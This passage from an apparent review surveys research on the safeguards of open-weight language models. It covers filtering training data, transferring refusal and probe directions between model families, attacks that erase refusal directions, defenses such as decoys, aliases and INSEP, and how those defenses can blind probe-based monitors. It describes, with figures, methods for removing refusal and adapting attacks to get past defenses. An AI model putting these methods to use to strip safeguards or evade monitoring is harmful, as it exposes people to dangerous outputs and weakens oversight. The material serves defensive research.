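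This is much stronger resistance than most safeguards have shown, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The test questions and the documents used in the attack cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

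Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied by its user. When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. This seriously limits filtering as a defense for models that can search the web, although a person who can find the right passage may not need a model's help to understand it. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

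Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering may work poorly for hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Their models were also small, had no chat training, and reached only about 50% on the standard questions even without filtering. A stronger model might work out some of what it was never taught.

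Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on this method, both using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which is evidence against the worry that a model must understand a subject before it can learn to decline questions about it.

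In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model to predict some of them badly, with one such step after every 50 ordinary ones. They then measured how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, after document filtering alone. It needed 230,000 after token filtering and 2.09 million after Glarou and Jaggi's method. After much longer fine-tuning, their method no longer did better than token filtering on medical questions.

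A novel's worth of text is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models differed in size and subject, and a model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it learns many facts. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's result is a reason not to assume that every filtered model would withstand as much as O'Brien and colleagues' models did.

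Filtering avoids some of the drawbacks of variety. It doesn't depend on secrecy, every developer can use the same filter, and auditors can keep using the same tests. Developers would still need to coordinate, because one capable model trained on unfiltered data gives attackers the dangerous knowledge the others lack. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, calls the work a proof of concept and says filtering accurately at scale is very hard. A filter that removes too little leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and one that removes too much makes the model worse for biologists and doctors. Several leading developers have said they filter their training data for harmful material, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had explained precisely what they removed or how they had checked the results.

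## How much models really have in common

Shared directions can help attackers or defenders only to the extent that models share them. The strongest evidence is that one procedure can find each model's own direction, which is the loosest sense of sharing. There is less evidence that directions can be transferred from one model to another, and most of it concerns concepts other than refusal. An attempt to copy a refusal vector unchanged between unrelated models failed.

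### The same vector, unchanged

A model and its fine-tuned successors can share a vector because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. That is probably why Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests kept working on later versions of the models he trained them on. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found similar stability in the lists of numbers a model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. They sampled 20,000 tokens, measured how similar each token's list was to each of the others, and compared the results between models. The correlation between Llama 3 base models and their chat versions was close to 1, so chat training barely changed these similarities. But chat training also teaches the model to refuse, so a refusal vector may be less stable than the token lists.

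*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) tested one model's refusal direction on an unrelated model. The direction came from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank reply and fills it in over several rounds. It was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which, like most language models, writes one token after another. Neither the refusal rate nor a separate safety score changed measurably.

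The researchers concluded that the way a model represents refusal depends on its architecture, but one pair of models is limited evidence for this. They seem to have applied the vector directly, without a fitted map. As with the imaginary models A and B, that can fail even when the architecture is the same, so two ordinary models from different companies might well have given the same result.

### Two rules for carrying a direction

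Sadeghi and Becker provide the most careful test of transfer between families. They fitted a map from each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) to each of the others, using 12,800 neutral texts. Half the texts were sentences from Wikipedia, and half were the first parts of the same sentences. None were labelled for truthfulness or sentiment, the two main concepts.

Steering vectors and probes transfer between models by different rules. The researchers applied the map from the first model to the second to each steering vector. For a probe, they used the map in the opposite direction to find the probe in the second model that would give the same score.

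The two rules can turn the same vector into different ones. If model C's first number is the sum of model A's two numbers, and its second is the same as A's second, then A's averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones become (4, 1) and (2, 1) in C. The steering vector (2, 0) stays the same, because raising A's first number by 2 raises only C's first number, also by 2. The probe (1, 0) measures A's first number, which equals C's first number minus C's second, so in C the probe becomes (1, −1). It gives 3 for an average harmful request and 1 for an average harmless one, as it did in A. Using the steering rule for the probe would leave it as (1, 0), which in C measures the sum of A's two numbers. If A's second number varies a lot between requests, that probe no longer separates the classes well.

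The same mistake makes transfers between real models fail. Probes transferred to Gemma kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe under the correct rule. Under the steering rule they kept at most 17%, and one did worse than chance. Steering vectors transferred from Gemma to other models had 62 to 81% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector under the correct rule, and almost none under the probe rule. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, unless the researchers used the correct rule.

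### What survived the transfer

For probes, Sadeghi and Becker measured the share of above-chance performance that survived:

(AUC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUC of the model's own probe − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 removes the score that guessing would achieve. For example, if the transferred probe scored 0.84 and the model's own probe scored 0.90, the ratio would be 0.34/0.40, or 0.85. For steering, they divided the effect of the transferred mean difference by the effect of the receiving model's own. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strengths so that both mean differences changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount.

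| From | To | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama | Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma | Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma | Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

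Steering kept less of its effect than probing did in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen. On average, steering kept 58% of its effect for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment.

Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiments that a ratio of at least 0.8 would count as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. By this standard, only the transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. The two sentiment transfers into Qwen showed strong sharing for both. The other nine comparisons were inconclusive because their steering ratios fell between the two thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between probe and steering results as a tendency.

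Part of the difference comes from how they measured it. AUC can't exceed 1, and the models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98. In that range, a large loss of separation lowers the score only a little. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means the two averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Cutting that distance by a third, to 1.8, still leaves an AUC of about 0.90, or roughly 84% of the above-chance performance. When the researchers compared distances instead, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation and beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

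Some of the loss in steering may also occur because the maps poorly translate concepts that the models share. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. All 12 comparisons also involve the same three models, so an oddity in one of them affects many of the results.

A third concept showed the same tendency more clearly. Its direction, which the researchers call "unknown", separates factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly from those it can answer. Transferred probes kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors, which made models more likely to say that they didn't know, kept 30 to 79% of their effect on answers that were wrong and uncertain. Probes transferred better than steering vectors in all six pairs, by every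 measure the researchers used.

A transferred vector can also work without resembling the receiving model's own. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen were no closer to Gemma's mean difference than vectors computed from shuffled labels, yet they had about 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference is unusual, because it steers sentiment well but hardly detects it. Researchers therefore have to test what a direction does in the new model to find out whether it is portable, because measuring the angle between two vectors isn't enough.

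### If reading transfers better than changing

A monitor only has to detect a concept, while steering and refusal removal have to change the model's behavior. If probes do transfer better than steering vectors, that would favor defenders, because a host could reuse a monitor on another model with modest losses, while an attacker who reused a refusal direction would lose more.

The weaker transfer of steering would hinder attackers only slightly, because they can easily find the direction in the model they want to alter and rarely need a transfer. Sadeghi and Becker also tested only ways of pushing a model along a direction, whereas refusal removal erases one, and erasing might transfer better or worse. Weaker transfer would also hurt some defenders, namely hosts that want to steer a new model toward refusal with an old vector.

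Defenders would benefit most where labeled examples are hard to get or risky to share. An organization with a collection of dangerous biology questions could train a probe on one open-weight model and publish the probe but not the questions. Other people could then use ordinary text to transfer the probe to their own models.

But a transferred probe that keeps 85% of its above-chance performance may catch far fewer harmful requests than the model's own probe. Suppose the model's own probe has an AUC of 0.96. Keeping 85% of the amount above 0.5 gives the transferred probe an AUC of about 0.89. A host that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests has to set a high threshold. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, the model's own probe would catch about 56% of harmful requests at that threshold, and the transferred one about 28%. A host would probably want to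 use a transferred probe only until it had enough examples to train a new one.

### Transferring refusal itself

The evidence on transferring refusal is weaker than that for truthfulness and sentiment. Lee, Weber and colleagues transferred steering vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. They fitted the map between models to token vectors instead of activations. In most cases, the transferred vectors had much the same effect as the larger model's own vectors at a range of strengths.

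The result is less relevant than it sounds, because the "refusal" test used multiple-choice questions. One asked whether there is a God, and the answer counted as a refusal was that the model has no personal beliefs. A vector that favors this answer may have little to do with declining to help build a weapon. The models also belong to one family, use the same tokens, and were probably trained on much of the same data.

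*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026), a January preprint by one independent researcher, reports that interventions transferred between families consistently reduced refusals across eight pairs of models. The failed transfer from LLaDA to Llama doesn't contradict this, since a vector that is useless when copied may work once translated. It does rule out a single list of numbers that works as a refusal direction in every model. Cristofano's result still needs independent replication, so whether translated refusal directions work reliably between families remains an open question.

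### One refusal direction or several

Most work on refusal relies instead on the shared procedure, and researchers dispute what that procedure finds. Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each model they tested. If refusal involves several directions, two people could apply the same procedure to the same model and get different vectors.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of several perpendicular vectors and every mixture of them with positive weights. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions.

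Under the researchers' definition, adding any direction in a five-dimensional cone makes the model refuse, and erasing any one of them stops its refusals, so the cone doesn't amount to five separate safeguards. Suppose a model's activations average (3, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, and the model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 5. Adding (4, 0), (0, 4) or (2, 2) to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Erasing the first number from a harmful request leaves (0, 3), and erasing the second leaves (3, 0), so either change stops the refusal. The imaginary model that checked separately for weapons, cyberattacks and fraud was different, because an attacker had to erase three directions to remove every refusal.

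The example also shows that perpendicular directions can belong to one mechanism, since this model uses only the sum. Wollschläger and colleagues recognized this problem and set a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across the model's layers. They report that several refusal directions pass. If so, refusal has more than one mechanism, though one of the directions could still be enough to switch it off.

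Cones should make transfer easier, because a vector that lands anywhere in the receiving model's cone should work. Something similar might explain how the sentiment vectors could steer Gemma while pointing away from its own mean difference, although Sadeghi and Becker didn't look for cones. Wollschläger and colleagues also found cleaner directions than the mean difference. Erasing the mean difference lowered scores on a test of truthfulness, and their directions reduced this damage by 40% on average. Two models may therefore have more in common than their mean differences suggest.

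*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* observes that models decline requests for many reasons. A request may be dangerous or incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so even a 60-degree angle indicates that two directions have something in common. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

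These differences hardly mattered for steering. The researchers tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model should have refused. As they steered more strongly, the model refused more of the harmful requests and more of the harmless ones, and the trade-off was nearly the same for all 11 directions. The directions did produce different styles of refusal, such as appeals to policy or requests for more information.

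Erasing a direction revealed a bigger difference between the categories. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the other categories. Erasing a single direction computed from all the categories suppressed refusals of every kind. An attacker who cares only about safety refusals therefore gains little from knowing about the other categories, and those categories give a defender little protection.

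To measure what two models have in common, researchers need a shared procedure that includes a shared set of examples. If one team estimates refusal from dangerous requests and another from a mixture that includes unanswerable questions, their directions may differ by 60 degrees even in the same model. They could easily mistake this for a difference between models.

Some of the gap between categories may also come from their subject matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one type of set, a request for a fictional person's phone number tests whether the model admits that it can't know, and a request for a real person's private number tests whether it protects privacy. Each request has a harmless counterpart with similar wording. In six models, three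 of which were further trained versions of the other three, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were only 37 to 46 degrees apart in the layer where they were closest.

Even so, the two kinds of refusal weren't interchangeable. A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their counterparts with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety, where guessing gives 50%. This limits what anyone can infer from Sadeghi and Becker's results for "unknown". That direction is the closest of their concepts to refusal, because it mostly separates questions a model declines from questions it answers correctly. But a direction learned from knowledge refusals may be a poor guide to the one that governs refusal of dangerous requests.

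### Harmfulness and refusal

All of these studies leave it unclear whether a refusal direction represents the judgment that a request is harmful or the decision to decline it. The two usually occur together, so researchers need cases where only one is present. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They studied two Llama models and a Qwen model, and recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the special markers that separate the request from the reply.

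At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, even for harmful requests that the model would answer and harmless ones that it would refuse. At the last marker, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The mean difference between the groups therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the cosine between these directions was about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

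Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers devised a test in which they should have opposite effects. They gave the model harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is a kind of refusal. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, though it comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

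Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction was similar across categories of risk, while the harmfulness direction varied more. This is compatible with the larger differences among the 11 categories, because many of those had nothing to do with risk. The refusal direction is therefore more convenient for attackers to share, since a single direction can cover many kinds of dangerous request. A monitor that uses the harmfulness direction may need examples of each kind.

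Such a monitor may still work after some tampering. The researchers fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its activations at the end of those requests still represented them as harmful. The refusal signal also changed little, so the fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model used this information more than the information itself. A host could still detect dangerous requests to a model that a customer had altered in this way. The researchers tested only this narrow form of fine-tuning, and other kinds might do more damage.

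A monitor built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples worked better against some attacks than others. Among harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, it caught 75% of those reworded to sound persuasive and 54% of those placed inside a prepared template. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests, caught 18% of the first group and 91% of the second.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal might also affect transfer between model families. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps to plain sentences, without the markers that chat models use, and Chen and colleagues suspected that missing markers had spoiled some of their own transfers. If models encode refusal at those markers and harmfulness at the end of the user's text, a map fitted to plain text should transfer harmfulness better than refusal. That would favor defenders, who mainly need to detect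 harmful requests. Researchers could test this by transferring both directions between the same models, once with a map fitted to plain text and once with a map fitted to chats.

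## Whether altered representations resist removal, and what they cost monitoring

Researchers have tested four ways to make refusal harder to remove: training a model on more varied refusals, training it to refuse while its refusal direction is missing, planting false signals that mislead anyone who estimates the direction, and making harmful and harmless requests look alike along that direction. Most of these defenses work well against the simplest form of refusal removal but much worse against attackers who adapt. They also create a problem for defenders, because a monitor may depend on the signal that the defense hides.

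### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, making it easy to remove. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined to help, and gave an ethical reason. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model and two small Qwen models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful.

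Erasing the refusal direction from the original models cut the share of harmful requests they refused by 78 to 80 percentage points, from 93–100% to 14–21%. The retrained models refused every request before the attack and 91–97% after it, a loss of at most 9.1 points. Before any attack, the retrained models scored about a point lower than the originals on a test of general knowledge.

The attack did more damage to the retrained models' abilities. In the Llama model, the knowledge score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of replies were no longer well formed. This counts in the defense's favor, because an attacker would be left with a worse model. But the damage also makes the refusal figures less certain, because an automated judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe and probably counted garbled ones as safe.

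Abu Shairah and colleagues think the longer refusals work because they keep harmful and harmless requests apart inside the model. Their evidence is the distance between the average activations for the two classes, which the attack shrank by 38% in the smallest original Qwen model but by only 13% in the retrained version. The Llama results fit this explanation badly. After the attack, the retrained model refused 93% of harmful requests and the original refused 21%, even though the distance was smaller in the retrained model (61) than in the original (83).

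The tests covered only one attack, which erases a single direction, and no model with more than 7 billion weights. A drawback of the format is that the overview comes before the refusal, so a model asked about faking email addresses first explains what that involves.

### Training a model to refuse without its direction

A developer can also erase the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway, so it learns to rely on whatever signal remains. ReFAT and DeepRefusal, both published in 2025, work this way. DeepRefusal erases the direction at random, which teaches the model to rebuild its refusal. According to the review of defenses in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), ReFAT cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and DeepRefusal cut success rates by about 95%.

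ReFAT did less well when other researchers tested it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) attacked a published version of Llama-3-8B trained with ReFAT. Erasing the refusal direction succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary model. But an automated search for the most effective edit succeeded on 85.3%, almost as often as on the ordinary model (88.7%). The trained model also answered only 60% of harmless requests that sound harmful, while the ordinary model answered 95%. Results also varied between model families, with erasure succeeding on none of the requests to a ReFAT version of Yi-1.5-9B but on 58% of those to a ReFAT version of Mistral-7B.

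This is probably because the training prepares a model for one particular estimate of the refusal direction. An attacker who uses different examples, or a different part of the model, gets a different estimate.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes a related method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), designed to be added to defenses against fine-tuning. The paper reports that ART reduces the success of attacks that need no training by 10 to 20%.

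### Decoys and aliases

A mean difference picks up whatever differs most between two sets of activations, whether or not it causes refusal. In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues described a defence that exploits this. It reprograms a few neurons that normally contribute little so that, when a request is harmful, they add a large component to the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who uses the mean difference to estimate the refusal direction then gets a vector that points mostly along the added component.

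Suppose the real refusal signal contributes 2 to the difference between the averages, and the decoy contributes 20 at right angles to it. The overlap between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction is

2 / √(2² + 20²) ≈ 0.1

where 1 means that they are the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular. The estimate is about 84 degrees off. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this result for attackers who erase several directions. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing, though, so their experiments matter more than the proof.

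On Llama-3-8B, the decoy reduced the standard attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%. Across six model families, the rate stayed below 10%. The method took about two minutes per run on one processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for defenses that retrain the model. A site that hosts thousands of models could therefore apply it to versions whose makers would never retrain them.

The decoy did less well against stronger attacks. The automated search succeeded on 18% of requests, and an attacker who re-estimated the direction after each edit, for up to eight rounds, succeeded on 65%. The retrained models did little better against this second attacker, who succeeded on 60% of requests against ReFAT and 58% against RepBend, the strongest of the trained defenses in this test. Muhamed and colleagues had also tried 14 other quick edits. Three that changed the model's activations in simple, linear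 ways failed once the attacker re-estimated the direction, and the attacker then succeeded on 68 to 92% of requests.

The best number of decoys depends on the attack, which the defender has to guess. If a defender can add only a fixed total amount of decoy signal, *B*, and divides it evenly among *k* perpendicular directions, each direction gets *B*/√*k*, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single one would be. In the experiments, going from one group of decoy neurons to four raised the success rate of an attack on one direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success rate of an attack on 16 directions from 5% to 2%.

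In August 2026, the independent researcher Truong proposed hiding the refusal signal instead of drowning it out (*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, 2026). The method changes the parts of a model that write the signal so that they write a random substitute, or alias. It also adjusts the parts that read the signal so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original. The model behaves much as before, but the refusal direction is harder to find.

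Truong tested two models against one attack and measured refusal with a score, not a percentage. In Llama-3-8B, the attack lowered the score from about 10 to 5.7 without the defense and to 7.8 with it. In Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from about 7 to −16.0 without the defense and to −1.3 with it, and Truong accepts that the attack still partly succeeded. The Gemma model's accuracy on arithmetic problems also dropped from 56% to 34%.

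He warns that aliases are useless if the unprotected weights are already public, since an attacker can modify those instead. This limit applies to every defense in this section. Researchers have mostly demonstrated these defenses on models whose original versions anyone can still download, so the experiments show what developers could do for future releases.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

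In November 2026, researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase published a defense that tries to remove the difference the attacker measures. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, start by scoring each request along the mean difference, as a probe would. They then calculate how separable the two classes are:

separability = (average harmful score − average harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores)

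If the two classes have average scores of 3 and 1, each with a variance of 0.25, the separability is 4/0.5, or 8. If training moves the averages to 1.2 and 1 and raises each variance to 1, the separability falls to 0.04/2, or 0.02. The scores then overlap almost completely, and the mean difference gives little information about what separates the classes.

At each step of training, the method picks the requests that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts the model to make them harder to tell apart. Other training goals keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as it did before. Without these goals, the model could make requests hard to tell apart by losing the ability to refuse, or by breaking down altogether.

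Training on these other goals alone, without hiding the difference between harmful and harmless requests, produced about half of the full method's improvement. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines safety and usefulness, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B got 0.47, the version trained on the other goals alone got 0.69, and the full method got 0.88.

### INSEP against six other defenses

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defenses: INSEP, ReFAT, ART, Truong's aliases and three broader methods. Of the broader methods, circuit breaking scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, latent adversarial training has the model practice behaving safely while an adversary disturbs its activations, and Booster is meant to resist fine-tuning on harmful material. The researchers applied each defense to eight models from six families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, and tested the resulting models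 against five attacks. Four of the attacks edited the model's weights, and the fifth wrote the start of the model's reply.

Harm alone is a misleading measure, because a model that produces gibberish or refuses everything does no harm. The researchers therefore scored each defense as

(1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of general knowledge retained

Harm is the average over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that address the question. Knowledge retained can't exceed 1. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, the harm scores under the five attacks were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, which average about 0.075. The lowest of the three quality measures was 0.936, for over-refusal, and the model lost no knowledge. The score is therefore

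(1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865

The undefended model had an average harm of 0.504 and a lowest quality measure of 0.949, which gives 0.470.

The table gives averages over the eight models. The third column uses the most harmful attack on each model instead of the average, because a real attacker would choose the one that works best.

| Defense | Mean score | Score under worst attack | Mean harm | Models on which it scored below no defense |
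|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 3 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 | 2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 | 3 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 | 5 |
| Aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 | 4 of 7 |

INSEP had the highest mean score on all eight models, from 0.629 on Mistral-7B to 0.865 on Qwen2.5-7B. Every other defense scored below the undefended model at least once. Several defenses got low harm scores by damaging the model. Latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003 on a small Llama model, which then refused 86% of harmless requests. Aliases reduced harm to 0.007 on a small Gemma model, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. Under the worst attack, INSEP scored highest on seven of the eight models. Circuit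 breaking scored slightly higher on Mistral-7B, but at least 38% of the replies from the circuit-broken model were incoherent or evasive.

The researchers invented both the winning defense, INSEP, and the score, so an independent comparison is desirable. They ran the other methods at their published settings, which were not chosen for these models. They also tested ART on its own, although its designers meant it to be added to another defense. Only INSEP had a training goal aimed specifically at the attack that begins the reply, but leaving out that attack hardly changes the averages, with INSEP at 0.789 and the next best defense at 0.540. The researchers also tried 100 versions each of INSEP and four other defenses on Qwen2.5-7B. The best version they report of those other defenses reached 0.763, below INSEP at its ordinary settings.

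Muhamed and colleagues' results support part of the comparison. They also found that ReFAT fails against some attacks and that a defense can work on one model and fail on another. In their tests, circuit breaking stopped every attempt to erase the direction from Yi-1.5-9B but only about a fifth of those on Qwen3-8B. A developer therefore can't assume that a defense that worked on someone else's model will work on their own. INSEP worked more consistently across models than the other defenses in the comparison, but the comparison doesn't include the longer refusals or the decoys, which appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their tests.

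### Attacks that the comparison left out

Brugere and colleagues tested fine-tuning separately from the five attacks, on a Llama model with a billion weights. After a short period of harmful training, INSEP's harm score was 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. None of the seven defenses differed from the undefended model by more than 0.07, and four were worse. The researchers left fine-tuning out of the main comparison partly because the defenses all performed similarly against it. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but developers still need to worry about fine-tuning, because an attacker whom INSEP stops can switch to it. Fine-tuning also weakened every model in TamperBench.

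The comparison also left out attackers who optimize a new direction against the defended model. The attacks estimated their directions on that model, but mostly from the kinds of requests INSEP had trained on. In one small Llama model, an attacker who used a separate collection of requests did no better, with a harm score of 0.033. An attacker who searched for a direction in more places in the same model raised the worst harm score to 0.328, still much lower than the undefended model's 0.795. Extending INSEP's training to those places lowered the score to 0.133. INSEP's advantage could shrink a good deal against an attacker who keeps adapting, given what repeated estimation did to the decoys and the trained defenses.

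Defenses built to resist fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to erasing the model's refusal direction. Kuo and colleagues tested two such defenses. One trains the model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning, and the other makes the model's general abilities collapse if someone trains it on harmful material. On one set of harmful requests, erasing the refusal direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 5% to 26% with the first defense and from 2% to 73% with the second. These figures favor the attacker, because the researchers tried dozens of variations of the attack and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Ten variations chosen in advance still achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

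*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same conclusion with three models. Safeguards hardened against fine-tuning remained brittle when the attacker instead manipulated prompts or erased the refusal direction. The paper recommends testing models before release against tampering with their prompts, activations and weights.

A developer who wants to stop determined attackers would therefore have to combine defenses and check that they don't interfere with one another. Little evidence so far suggests that ordinary progress in newer releases will solve the problem. In November 2026, Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer ones were not always harder to modify.

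### What a hidden signal costs monitors

A host that builds a probe from the mean difference does the same calculation as an attacker, so a defense that spoils the attacker's estimate should also spoil the probe. This is only an inference for most of the defenses, because the researchers measured how well refusal survived but not how well a probe worked.

Brugere and colleagues measured how well activations at one layer of the one-billion-parameter Llama model separated harmful from harmless requests before and after INSEP training. Scores along the mean difference had an AUC of 0.997 before training and 0.488 afterwards, which is no better than guessing. But after training, a linear classifier that also accounts for how activations vary within each class still had an AUC of 0.999.

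The same thing can happen in the imaginary model A, where a random amount shifts both numbers together and the best probe subtracts the second from the first. If the random amount has a variance of 1 and training shrinks the gap between the averages from 2 to 0.2, the first number alone gives an AUC of only about 0.56, but subtracting the second number from it still classifies every example correctly.

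A host could lose almost all of its ability to monitor the model if it keeps its old method, but very little if it trains a better probe. The better probe doesn't need many more resources, but the host has to know that it needs one. These figures are for probes built on the defended model, so they don't show whether a probe from an earlier version would keep working, as Tsatsos's did after ordinary further training. That seems less likely here, because INSEP deliberately changes the direction that such a probe may be reading.

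The score of 0.999 probably overstates how well the classifier would work in real monitoring. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions on subjects far from the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate the two sets by topic. Brugere and colleagues found that the classifier's direction also separated them at the first layer of the undefended model, before any processing related to refusal, and concluded that it tracks the content of a request. A host would have to distinguish a request for help with a cyberattack from a legitimate question about security, which is harder.

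INSEP may make it even harder for a monitor to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The distance between the two classes, relative to the variation within them, fell from 18.6 to 4.7 during ordinary training and to 2.7 when the researchers trained six times as long. The classifier's average AUC dipped to 0.974 along the way but ended at 0.996, probably because the classes started so far apart. Borderline requests start closer together, so a similar loss of separation could leave a monitor unable to tell many of them apart. Testing the defended model on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would show whether this happens.

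INSEP also weakens the shared procedure, because two hosts that followed it with different examples would no longer get the same direction. Directions estimated from separate sets of examples were almost identical in the original model, with a cosine of 0.99, but in the defended versions the cosine averaged about 0.8, an angle of roughly 37 degrees.

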